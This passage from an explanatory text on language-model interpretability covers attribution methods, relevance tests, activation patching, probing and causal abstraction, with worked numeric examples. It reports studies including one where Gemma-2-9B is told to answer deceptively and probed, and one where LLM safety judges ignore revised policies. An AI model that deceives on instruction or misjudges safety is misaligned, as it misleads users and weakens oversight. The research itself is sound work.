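| Feature ablation | Fall in the answer's logit when a blank token replaces it | 19.8% | 17.9% | Later |
| Integrated gradients | Sensitivity of the answer's logit to the token, averaged between a blank prompt and the real one | About 9% | Less than ablation | Later |
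| Attention weights | Attention it receives from the most influential head in the last layer | About 9% | Less than ablation | Earlier |
| MechLight | Attention it receives from the head, in any layer, that most favours the given answer over its rival | 16.5% | 24.9% | Earlier |

The figures for memory come from passages that contradicted a stored fact. Even the best method removed only about a quarter of the uncertainty, and all four became less accurate as the prompts grew longer. When Sun and colleagues reversed the order of the passages, the bias towards the earlier or later one remained, so it did not depend on the content. Integrated gradients and attention weights had nevertheless done well on a more common test, which removes the highest-scoring tokens and measures how much the answer changes. All four methods also start from the model's answer, so they explain that answer rather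 than predict which source the model will use.

Ablation can also give low scores to two passages that both report a worn seal, because removing either one leaves the other in the prompt. Removing both would reveal their influence.

Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be persuasive without matching the model's decision process. For example, a highlight on "worn seal" looks convincing because a human reader would rely on those words, whether or not the model did.

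Attention weights are easy to misread in this way because they show how strongly a position draws on a token, but not what it takes from it or what happens next. The direct contribution of one attention head to the margin is approximately

Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · d),

where aᵢ is the weight on token i, vᵢ is the vector that the head carries over from that token, and d is the direction in which the readout favours "seal" over "filter". Suppose the first token of the file gets a weight of 0.70 and vᵢ · d is 0.1, while the word "seal" gets a weight of 0.05 and vᵢ · d is 30. The first token adds 0.07 to the margin and "seal" adds 1.5, although the first token gets fourteen times as much attention.

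The first tokens in a prompt often attract a great deal of attention even when their meaning is unimportant. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) describes these tokens as "attention sinks". A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it must attend to some tokens even when nothing in the prompt is useful to it. Later layers can also cancel what a head contributes, so a large direct contribution may not reach the answer.

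Low attention to a word is equally weak evidence that the model ignored it. Attention can carry information from the whole sentence "The inspection found a worn seal" to the full stop after it, and a later position can then get the finding from there. The last position would give "seal" almost no attention, but replacing that word with "filter" could still change the answer.

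## Testing whether the model treats information as relevant

Suppose the maintenance file records that the inspection found a worn seal. This finding is relevant to what caused the failure but not to which part the workshop ordered in May. Its relevance depends on the questions and the file, not on the model. Only a difference in the finding's influence on the model's answers to the two questions is evidence that relevance plays a part in the computation. If we ask the model whether the finding is relevant or what influenced its answer, its reply is a separate output that it may compute differently from the answer.

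### One passage under two questions

In the basic test, the tester pairs a passage with each of two questions, only one of which depends on the passage, then swaps the passage's content and asks both questions again. Both questions should have the same two possible answers, so that the tester can compare the same margin. In the pump file, an order record could state that the workshop ordered a seal in May. The table gives invented margins for "seal" over "filter".

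| Question | Inspection found a worn seal | Inspection found a clogged filter | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What caused the failure? | +1.7 | −1.3 | 3.0 |
| Which part did the workshop order in May? | +4.1 | +3.7 | 0.4 |

The part of the influence that depends on relevance is the difference between the two effects:

3.0 − 0.4 = 2.6.

If the swap moved the margin by 3.0 under both questions, the difference would be zero, even though the finding strongly influenced the model. This could happen if any mention of a seal made the word "seal" more probable, whatever the question. The difference would also be zero if the swap moved neither margin, but in that case the model would not have used the finding. A tester should therefore report both effects as well as the difference.

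Comparing only the answers could miss an indiscriminate influence here, because the order record already favours "seal" so strongly that a swap could reduce the margin from +5.4 to +2.4 without changing the answer.

The order question also needs its own check. If the tester changes the order record from a seal to a filter, the answer to the order question should change and the answer about the cause should not. If the order answer stays the same, the small effect of 0.4 might only mean that the model always answers that question the same way.

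Putting the question after the file helps because later words cannot affect the internal states at the passage, so those states are identical under both questions. Any difference in the passage's influence must then arise at the question or later. If the question comes first, the model can process the passage differently as it reads it.

### Judging relevance and acting on it

What a model says about relevance and what it does can combine in four ways.

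| | The information changes the answer | The information does not change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The model judges that it should count** | It says that the inspection matters to the cause, and its answer follows the swap | GLM-5.1 points out the flaw in a plan but supplies the plan anyway |
| **The model judges that it should not count** | It says that a character could not hear a remark, then has the character repeat it | GPT-6 Sol says that the character could not hear the remark, and the character does not repeat it |

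The two examples in the bottom row come from *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026). Games often give a language model a full record of a scene and ask it to speak as one character, who should know only part of what the record contains. In one scene, Alex says the glove is in the church, and the record flags the remark as inaudible to another character, Mira Sen. When a companion asks Mira what she has learned about the item, Qwen3.5-9B replies as Mira that she heard Alex mention the glove in the church. In a separate prompt, the same model correctly answers that Mira did not hear the remark.

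The remark is relevant to the companion's question, but it should influence the answer only if the character had access to it. The test therefore keeps the question fixed and varies the flag that marks whether the character had access.

A character might also name the right place by luck. To allow for this, each scene has a twin with a different hidden fact, such as a broom in the stairwell. A reply counts as a *target* if it names the object or place in its own scene, and as a *foil* if it names one from the twin. Net use is

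D = share of replies with the target − share of replies with the foil.

If 70% of replies named the target and 5% named the foil, net use would be 65 percentage points. Guesses made without using the hidden fact are equally likely to name the target or the foil, so they cancel out on average.

Zhang ran a confirmation test on 96 new scenes with invented characters. Across 11 open-weight models, net use averaged 74.7 points for unheard speech, 72.0 for other people's private messages, 60.6 for hidden actions and 35.6 for speech in a language the character did not know. The overall average was 60.7 points, and it was the same among replies where the model had correctly stated what the character could perceive, so misreading the record cannot explain most of the net use.

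The accessible controls change only the flag, so that the character can hear, see or understand the event. For four of the models, characters used the information in 92.8% of these replies, while net use without access averaged 64.1 points. The flag therefore made a difference of nearly 30 points, though the comparison is approximate because the first figure does not subtract foils. These models took some account of access, but far less than the task required.

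More explicit wording helped more in some cases than in others. On a smaller set of 24 scenes, flagging the event directly instead of listing who had perceived it lowered net use by 18 to 33 points for hearing, language and sight, but by only 3.4 points for private messages. Adding a rule in ordinary prose lowered net use by another 18 to 38 points for hearing, sight and private messages, but by only 4 points for language.

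Five of six proprietary models did much better in an earlier set of scenes. Their net use was at most 9 points, and they still passed on nearly everything the character was allowed to know. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had a net use of 26.0 points when the record listed only the languages the character spoke. More reasoning reduced this to 3.0 points.

Good results could also depend on the format of the prompt. Gemma-4-31B never leaked unheard speech on one set of prompts, but changing only the layout of the scene record raised its net use to over 60 points. Four format changes together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's net use from 0 to 21 points. A tester who finds that a model follows the flag in one layout should therefore repeat the test in others.

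The models may leak because they write as an author who knows the whole scene. When Zhang asked them to write the line as the scene's author, they leaked almost as much as in role-play. Fiction often lets the reader know what a character has missed, so a model may have learned to draw on everything in the scene. The experiment did not examine the models' internal states, so this explanation is a guess.

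### When irrelevant text weakens an answer

A text can also affect the answer when it is irrelevant to the question. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put various sentences before "The capital of Germany is" and measured the change in the logit of "Berlin".

| Sentence before the question | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
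| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers lowered the logit almost as much as the false claim about Munich. But the logit alone can be misleading. On a full set of factual questions, short irrelevant sentences lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45 in Llama-3.1-8B, but lowered its margin over the strongest competing answer by only 0.28. Across five models, short irrelevant sentences changed this margin by between −0.5 and +0.3. Irrelevant paragraphs of about 100 tokens lowered it more, by 0.7 to 1.3.

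Kukreja and colleagues then traced what happens inside the models. At the position of the country's name, the feed-forward layers promoted associated words about as strongly with the irrelevant sentence as without it, so the sentence did not erase what the model had retrieved about Germany.

Some attention heads did copy the identity of earlier words in the sentence to the last position. When the researchers replaced the vector that a head took from one word and kept the attention weights fixed, the head's output shifted towards the replacement word.

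Other heads were selective. The researchers picked out heads that attend to the answer when the context states it. These heads gave only about 1% of their attention to unrelated text, compared with 19–27% to a correct answer stated in a matching sentence. We would expect this selectivity from a component that responds to relevance, but it did not prevent the loss.

One experiment tested where in the model the damage from an irrelevant sentence could be undone. It replaced the last-position outputs of the attention heads in the middle third of the layers with outputs from a run without that sentence. In four of the five models, this restored 41–90% of the logit that the right answer had lost. When the added sentence instead stated the answer, the same replacement removed 45–87% of the benefit, so these outputs carry the effects of both helpful and irrelevant text. Blocking the same heads from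 attending to the irrelevant sentence raised the logit by at most 0.17, so most of the effect probably reached them indirectly, for example through states at the words of the question.

Kukreja and colleagues also looked for *intrusion heads*, their term for individual attention heads that attend to the irrelevant text and contribute less to the right answer when it is present. The information such a head takes from "Computers are useful" promotes words like "Computers" but has almost no direct effect on "Berlin". The head's support for "Berlin" falls because it contributes less from the rest of the prompt, including the question.

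In Llama and Mistral, nearly all the attention that moved to the irrelevant sentence came from the marker at the start of the prompt, a common attention sink. The words of the question received about the same attention as before but contributed less. A change in the states at those positions could explain this, but the experiment does not show the cause.

Blocking about ten of these heads per model from attending to the context recovered, on average over four tasks, 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text. For example, Llama answered 68% of a set of questions correctly when it received only the two supporting passages. Adding eight irrelevant paragraphs lowered its accuracy to 18%, and blocking the heads raised it to 47%. On simple factual completions, a similar block reliably helped only three of the five models.

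Kukreja and colleagues acknowledge that the block does not detect relevance, so the tester has to specify which text the heads should not read. When a prompt contained both an irrelevant sentence and one that stated the answer, blocking the heads from all of that text made the right answer less likely in three models. The researchers' account also covers only selected components and does not explain how training produced them.

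### Distracting numbers

In an early test of distraction in 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to school maths problems and found that models solved fewer of them. Kukreja and colleagues repeated this test on models from 2023 and 2024. With written reasoning, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 66% to 38% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 64% to 47%. The accuracy of the much larger Qwen2.5-72B fell only from 90% to 84%, even though it had to answer without written reasoning.

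Newer models may be much harder to distract. The four recent models in the previous section solved nearly every maths problem that came after a long run of solved ones, but a misleading number inside a problem may be harder to ignore than solved problems before it.

A model could also get a perfect score on these tests by ignoring every sentence of the added kind, because the added sentence never matters. The two-question design avoids this. Take the problem "Ana buys 4 pens at £2 each, and her brother buys 3 pens." One question asks how much Ana spends, and another asks how many pens they buy altogether. Changing the brother's 3 to 5 should leave the first answer at £8 and raise the second from 7 to 9. A model that always ignores the brother's pens gets the total wrong, and one that always counts them gets Ana's spending wrong.

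### When another instruction makes a sentence matter

A sentence's relevance can depend on other parts of the prompt as well as on the question. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, then measured which word it would use to complete a sentence. They tested 870 ordered pairs of words.

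The pair "mouse" and "letter" illustrates the averages. When the prompt includes an instruction to read "letter" as "mouse", the model's probability of ending "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter" rises from 0% to 59%, and its probability of ending it with "mouse" falls from 18% to 2%.

The researchers next inserted a sentence between the instruction and the completion, without explaining why it was there. Such a sentence had little effect on its own, but when it followed an instruction, its effect depended on the instruction.

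| Instruction | Inserted sentence | Sentence to complete | Effect of the inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | The cat chased the tiny gray … | "Letter" remains the favourite |
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | The cat chased the tiny gray … | The favourite changes from "letter" to "mouse" |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | She put a stamp on the envelope and mailed the … | The favourite changes from "mouse" to "letter" |
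| Read "mouse" as "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | She put a stamp on the envelope and mailed the … | "Mouse" becomes less likely, but "letter" gains little |

In a test of 56 pairs with one wording of the instruction, the inserted sentences changed a word's probability by at most 10 points on their own and by up to 52 points after a redefinition.

Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that the model combines the instruction with the evidence about meaning in the later sentence. They do not rule out the simpler possibility that a word becomes more likely because it has just appeared. Repetition could explain the first three rows, because the model ends up favouring the word in the inserted sentence. It does not explain the last row, where repeating "mouse" makes "mouse" less likely. Distance from the instruction is not enough to explain the results either, because the sentence in the first row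 leaves the instruction's effect intact.

The sentence's influence depends on the instruction, but that does not make the influence appropriate. A user who asks for "letter" to mean "mouse" does not withdraw that request by mentioning a mouse that eats crumbs. A relevance test therefore needs a rule, fixed in advance, for when the sentence should matter. This experiment also used only one model. Its instruction was about how to interpret words, but the task was to produce them, and that mismatch may explain some of the results.

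### Safety judges that barely react

Irrelevant text had much less effect in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 13 models as safety judges, which classify a user's request as safe or unsafe. Some requests contained slang or referred to events after July 2024, which the judges were unlikely to know from training. The researchers added either a note that explained the unfamiliar term or a note that belonged to a different request.

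On 194 such requests, the right notes raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unsafe requests that a judge catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct.) The wrong notes barely changed most judges' scores. At first sight, this is the pattern we want, because only relevant text should affect the score.

Accuracy can stay the same even when verdicts change. For example, it would not change if an irrelevant note made 10 wrong verdicts right and 10 right verdicts wrong. Alloula and colleagues found that some verdicts changed after irrelevant notes. The judges that reacted most to relevant notes also tended to react most to irrelevant ones, so part of their sensitivity was indiscriminate. Some changes could also be random, since the judges' verdicts varied slightly between identical runs. Repeating each prompt without a note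 would show how many changes to expect by chance.

The study also varied the safety policy, which corresponds to the question in the pump example. Under one policy, any mention of self-harm counted as safe and any mention of sex as unsafe. The same feature of a request should therefore affect the verdict differently when the policy changes. On a set of requests in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts under revised policies, when they should have changed more than 15%.

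The judges could often apply the same rules when the task did not mention safety. Calling the categories "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe" more than doubled the rate at which their verdicts changed in response to the new policies. Most of them also followed an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. Their difficulty with the realistic policies therefore seems to come largely from what they had already learned to call unsafe.

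### Why irrelevant text matters in some tests and not others

These studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A sentence about computers can lower a logit without changing the answer, and a note can change individual verdicts without changing the average score. Measuring the safety judges' margins might reveal effects of irrelevant notes that don't show up in their verdicts.

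Alloula and colleagues found that notes changed verdicts about twice as often on the requests with new terms as on the multilingual ones. Within each set, verdicts changed more often when a request contained words rare in a large sample of web text. Word frequency is only a rough measure of what a model knows, but the pattern suggests that added text has more influence when the model has less relevant prior knowledge.

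The content of the extra text probably makes the largest difference. The remark that Mira could not hear is a complete answer to her companion's question, while a sentence about computers does not name a capital and a misplaced note about slang does not favour "safe" or "unsafe". The studies also used different models and tasks, so comparing their results cannot show how much each factor contributes.

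A tester can find out whether the model is confusing two pumps or only reacting to a word by adding different irrelevant sentences to the same pump file. "The neighbouring pump had a clogged filter" gives a rival answer, but for the wrong pump. "The canteen serves filter coffee" contains the word "filter" but doesn't mention pumps, and "The canteen serves black coffee" mentions neither. If only the sentence about the neighbouring pump moves the margin towards "filter", the model has probably confused the two pumps. If the sentence about filter coffee moves it just as far, the word alone is enough to cause the shift.

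## Testing use by changing internal states

To test whether a particular internal state carries the inspection finding to the answer, a tester edits that state in the middle of a run and lets the remaining layers compute an answer from the edited version. Changing the pump report doesn't show which state does this, and a probe may read the finding from a copy the model doesn't use, like the unused sum in the digit-adding network.

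### Removal, patching and steering

For removal, or ablation, suppose h is the state and w is the direction the probe found. The tester can replace h with

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.

Removing the probe's direction w from the internal state h subtracts the part of h that lies along w, so the probe gives every report the same score. For example, removing w = (1, 0) from h = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). If the margin for "seal" shrinks, the model needed something along that direction to reach its usual margin.

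To patch, the tester records the layer-20 state while the model processes the worn-seal report, then inserts it at the same layer and position while the model processes the clogged-filter report. If the margin moves towards "seal", the state carries at least part of the difference between the two reports. The patch cannot test whether the model uses information the reports share, such as the fact that both concern a pump.

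Steering adds a direction d to the state, with a strength α:

h′ = h + αd.

If this makes "seal" more probable, then changing the state can affect the answer, but that doesn't show that the unaltered model relies on d. A tester who searches for a direction that raises the probability of "seal" may find one along which ordinary reports hardly differ. Steering along that direction can make "seal" more probable even though the unaltered model doesn't use it.

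Testers often express the effect of a patch as a recovery score:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

The clean run contains the original information and the corrupted run contains the rival. Suppose the margin for "seal" is 3.0 with the worn-seal report, −1.0 with the clogged-filter report, and 2.0 when the tester patches a state from the clean run into the corrupted one. The recovery is

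(2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 0.75.

The patch restored three-quarters of the difference in the margin, but this doesn't mean the state contains three-quarters of the information. The finding may pass through several states before the answer, and patching any one of them could give a recovery of 0.75, so the scores for different states don't have to add up to 1. A score can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, and it becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted margins are close.

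### Removing what a probe can read

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT needs the grammatical information that probes can find in it. BERT can predict a word from its final internal state at that word's position. The researchers removed six properties from these states, one at a time, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, such as a word's part of speech, from the states.
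2. Remove the directions that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and remove its directions too. Repeat until a probe does no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Let BERT predict words from the edited states.

Repeating the removal matters because a model can encode a property along many directions, and a probe trained after the first removal may recover it from the remaining ones.

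Any removal could damage predictions, whatever information it takes out, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. With nothing removed, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (such as subject) | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
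| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (such as person) | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing information about the broad part of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, so BERT needed something in the directions that carry it. Probes could also find the starts and ends of phrases much better than guessing, which would score about 59%, but removing that information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier in its processing. The result depends on the task. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, removing information about phrase ends lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

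The drop to 7.1% for grammatical relations is much less informative than it looks. BERT's states have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves very little, and removing random directions did almost as much damage.

Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance (about 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1). They conclude that a high probe score doesn't show that a model uses a property. But six properties are too few to measure a correlation well, and the damage also increased with the number of directions removed. If we instead define importance as how much more damage removal does than random removal, the correlation rises to about 0.6, which could still be chance. The phrase boundaries are better evidence for their conclusion, because the probe could detect them and removing that information had no harmful effect.

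A second control tests whether losing the property explains the damage. After removing a property, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels for it as extra input and retrained the part that predicts words. Accuracy rose from 61.9% to 97.3% when the property was broad part of speech, but reached only 73.8% when it was grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations must have destroyed other information too. Retraining with the labels improves accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing has been removed, which explains how a model retrained after removal could beat the original.

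### Predicting the result of a swap

Removing a state can show that it matters without showing what the model computes with it. Geiger and colleagues address this by stating a hypothesis precisely enough to predict the output after a patch. They call the patch an *interchange intervention*.

Suppose a network adds three digits, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then adds the third. The tester picks a state that might hold the first sum. For the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. If the hypothesis is right, replacing that state with the same state from a run on (4, 5, 6) should change the output to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

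An output of 12 supports the hypothesis, but a state that held the sum of the last two digits would give the same result, since 1 + 5 + 6 is also 12. A different pair of inputs can distinguish these two possibilities.

| What the state contributes to the output | Output with the state from (4, 5, 6) | Output with the state from (4, 5, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| The sum of the first two digits | 12 | 12 |
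| The sum of the last two digits | 12 | 14 |
| The sum of all three digits | 15 | 17 |

If the predictions hold for every pair of inputs and every intermediate value in the algorithm, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. Changing a value in the algorithm then always leads to the same output as making the corresponding change in the network. Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs, so a tester could check them all, but a language model has so many possible inputs that the tester can only check a sample of pairs.

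Geiger and colleagues tested whether BERT follows a hypothesised algorithm that determines how matching phrases in two sentences relate, then combines these relations to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. BERT partly matched the algorithm's predictions and got 88% of the hardest test questions right. An LSTM, an older type of network, got 46% right and showed no sign of the algorithm. The LSTM is a useful negative control because a method that found the algorithm in a network that cannot do the task would be suspect.

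The score should also give no credit for matches that would occur even if the state had no effect on the output. If the algorithm predicts that 60% of the swaps leave the verdict unchanged, swapping such a state matches 60% of the predictions. Reporting results separately for the swaps that should change the verdict avoids this problem.

### Features the probe reads and features the answer needs

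Two studies from 2026 removed smaller parts of internal states, called features, to compare what a probe reads with what affects a model's output. In Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, the features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an internal state as a sum of many possible features, few of them active at once:

h ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ,

where fᵢ is how active feature i is and dᵢ is its direction. Removing a feature means subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the state.

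Researchers told Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively and asked it whether factual statements were true or false. A linear probe at layer 20 separated the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly. The researchers then ranked 16,384 features twice, first by the overlap between each feature's direction and the probe's, |w·dᵢ|, and then by the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in the feature's activity would change the margin between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

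Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing equally large sets of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random sets changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the edits had not made its responses incoherent.

The selection method partly explains this result. Features shared by both rankings had to have a large gradient on the margin that determines the answer, and the probe-only set excluded such features. But selection can't be the whole explanation, because the 16 features with the largest gradients changed only 5.4% of the answers. The contrast was also smaller in other tests. Over five random samples of the data, shared features changed an average of 10.5% of answers, probe-only features 5.9% and random features 1.0%. When the researchers selected features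 on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%.

These results show that overlap with the probe is a poor way to choose individual features. A feature can point in the same direction as the probe but be almost inactive, and so add little to the state. When Tiwari and colleagues instead chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, which takes activity into account, removing them changed 17.6% of the answers. The results don't show that the probe found an unused direction, since removing its whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers.

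The shared features might represent whether each statement is true, or a general bias towards answering "True". In one test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues expected this, because removing evidence for "True" should favour "False". But removing a general bias would produce the same pattern, and the model had answered "True" 710 times before the edit, so there were many more "True" answers to change. Measuring how well the margin separates true from false statements before and after the removal would help to distinguish these explanations.

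In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a sharper contrast in Llama-3.2-1B. They used a transcoder, which is much like a sparse autoencoder but reproduces the output of the model's feed-forward layers. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the next token's logit. They then removed features that appeared in only one trace, or in both, and checked whether the model's top prediction for the next token changed.

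| Concept | Probe accuracy | Tokens changed: probe-exclusive features removed | Tokens changed: output-exclusive features removed | Tokens changed: shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 90.9% | 0% | 100% | 78% |
| Sentiment | 63.0% | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| Reasoning | 76.5% | 0% | 100% | 58% |
| Truthfulness | 55.2% | 0% | 100% | 17% |

Here too, the way the features were selected partly determines the result. The output-exclusive features are those the tracing method identified as important for the tested token, and the probe-exclusive set contains none of them, so removing the two sets is expected to have different effects. The experiment does confirm that the tracing method can predict the effects of removal.

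The conditions also didn't include an equally large set of random features. The output-exclusive sets contained about 200 to 370 features, and removing that many could change a token through general damage to the model. Palit and colleagues used 50 prompts per concept, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The truthfulness result is almost uninformative, because the probe was barely better than chance and removing its 11 or so exclusive features hardly changed even the probe's own score. In a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, removing the probe-exclusive features for truthfulness changed 25% of the tokens.

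The next token may also have little to do with the concept. Palit and colleagues give the example of a report that quotes a toxic message and then continues neutrally. A model can represent the toxicity without needing it to predict the next token, and might still use it a sentence later or when someone asks whether the message breaks the rules.

### Effects that do not show use

An edit can change the answer by damaging information other than its target. Amini and colleagues argue that it is often impossible to ensure that an edit to internal states changes only one property. For example, the directions that carry a noun's grammatical gender may also carry information about its meaning. Changing the gender in the sentence itself avoids this problem, and the tester can use the result as a benchmark. If an edit to the state changes only gender, the edited state should resemble the one the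 model computes for the altered sentence, and the answers should change in the same way.

Comparing the sizes of the edits can also show whether one edit has a larger effect only because it removes more. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, removing the 16 features that overlapped most with the probe took away 13.9% of the state's length on average, while removing the 16 shared features took away only 5.7%. Removing the shared features still changed more answers, so the amount removed does not explain their effect.

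Editing can also create a state that the model never produces, such as when a whole state is set to zero or steering uses a very large α. The later layers were not trained on such states, so their response may be irrelevant to normal processing. Using the average state, or a state from another real input, is usually safer than using zeros. For steering, α should keep the state within the range that ordinary inputs produce along d. Even with these precautions, the state may be unrealistic, because parts that are individually normal can form an abnormal combination.

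*Subspace illusions* show how this can go wrong even with a modest edit. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates the problem with a network that simply returns its input, x. The network has three hidden values:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

The output depends on x only through h₃. The value h₁ varies with x but is disconnected from the output. The value h₂ is connected to the output but dormant, meaning that it is zero for every input.

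Suppose we run the network on x = 3 and patch in values from a run on x = 7. The hidden values are (3, 0, 3) in the first run and (7, 0, 7) in the second. Copying both h₁ and h₂ gives (7, 0, 3), and the output stays at 3. Now suppose we patch only along the direction (1, 1, 0), which mixes h₁ and h₂ equally. The difference between the runs is (4, 0, 4), and its part along this direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding that to the first run gives (5, 2, 3), so the output becomes

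0 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7.

The patch has exactly the effect we would expect if this direction carried x to the output. It changes the output because it uses variation in the disconnected value to switch on the dormant one, which never happens in a normal run. The edit is half as long as the full difference between the two states, so limiting the size of edits would not have prevented the illusion. Steering can also change the output through the dormant value, since adding 2 to h₂ raises the output by 4.

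Three checks expose the problem in this network:

- Patch the whole component that contains the direction. Here, replacing both h₁ and h₂ does nothing.
- Take out the disconnected part of the direction and patch along the rest. Only h₂ remains, and it is zero in both runs, so the patch again does nothing.
- Compare how much the two parts vary over ordinary inputs. Here, h₁ varies and h₂ does not.

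The first check also reveals a large discrepancy in a real language model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which patching a single illusory direction in a feed-forward layer lowered the margin between two names by 46.7%, while patching the layer's entire output raised it by 8%. But a discrepancy does not prove that a direction is illusory, because other parts of the state can counteract the direction under test. A direction judged genuine in the 2023 study also had a larger effect than patching the whole state.

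In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that such effects can still be meaningful. Part of the disagreement depends on what the tester claims. In the example, changing the state along (1, 1, 0) can control the output, but the unaltered network does not send x to the output along that direction. A claim that the network uses information has to describe how the unaltered network sends that information to the output.

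Interchange interventions have a related problem. The tester needs a map between the algorithm's values and the network's states, often one learned from data. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Roughly speaking, a powerful enough map can identify the input from the network's state, calculate the algorithm's answer itself, and pick a state that makes the network produce that answer. A perfect match would then be no evidence of how the network normally reaches its answers.

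Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues point out that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't justify this restriction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small networks trained to repeat sequences can store information in clearly nonlinear forms, but reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that encodes a value in an algorithm nonlinearly. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable starting point, but they could miss nonlinear encodings. It is worth fitting whatever kind of map the tester allows to an untrained network or a deliberately wrong algorithm as well. If either control matches just as well on new inputs, the original match is not evidence for the hypothesis.

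### When an edit changes nothing

An edit can leave the answer unchanged even if the model uses the information. The edit may have moved the margin without changing the top answer, or it may have had opposing effects that cancelled out. Tiwari and colleagues changed 31% of the answers by removing 96 shared features, but only 10% by removing all 126. The lowest-ranked features pushed the margin the other way, so testing only the full set would have missed most of the effect.

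Information can also be spread over many layers and positions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B move through a maze drawn in text. They moved the player or the goal so that the best next move changed, then patched states between the original and altered versions. They patched layers 7, 15 and 23 separately, at the positions of the maze or just before or after the model's written reasoning. The model's move did not change in any of 456 runs.

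Patching all layers at once always changed the move, but only at the maze positions or at the token just before the answer. When both versions called for the same move, the patch left it unchanged in all 144 runs, so the edit did not simply disrupt the model. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the relevant information is spread across layers rather than confined to any one layer they tested.

The success of patching every layer provides limited information, because replacing the maze's states at every layer is almost the same as giving the model the other maze. Replacing the token before the answer at every layer can also copy over a decision the model has already made. Single-layer patches may have failed because the original information was still available at other positions. By layer 15, for example, the states of words after the maze may already contain information about the goal from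 earlier layers, and a patch to the maze at layer 15 would not change them. If the written reasoning already names the original move, the model can also still read it after a patch. Patching blocks of neighbouring layers, and including the later positions, could show how many layers and positions an edit has to cover to change the answer.

A model may also have several ways to produce the same answer. In *overdetermination*, two sources are active and either is enough to produce the answer. For example, state A might carry the finding from the inspection sentence and state B the same finding from the report's summary. A *backup* has no effect in the normal run and takes over only when the usual source fails. The table gives invented margins for "seal". In the backup case, A is the usual source and B is the backup.

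| Edit | Overdetermination | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Remove A | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Remove B | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Remove A and B | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Remove A and hold B at its value from the normal run | 3.0 | −1.0 |

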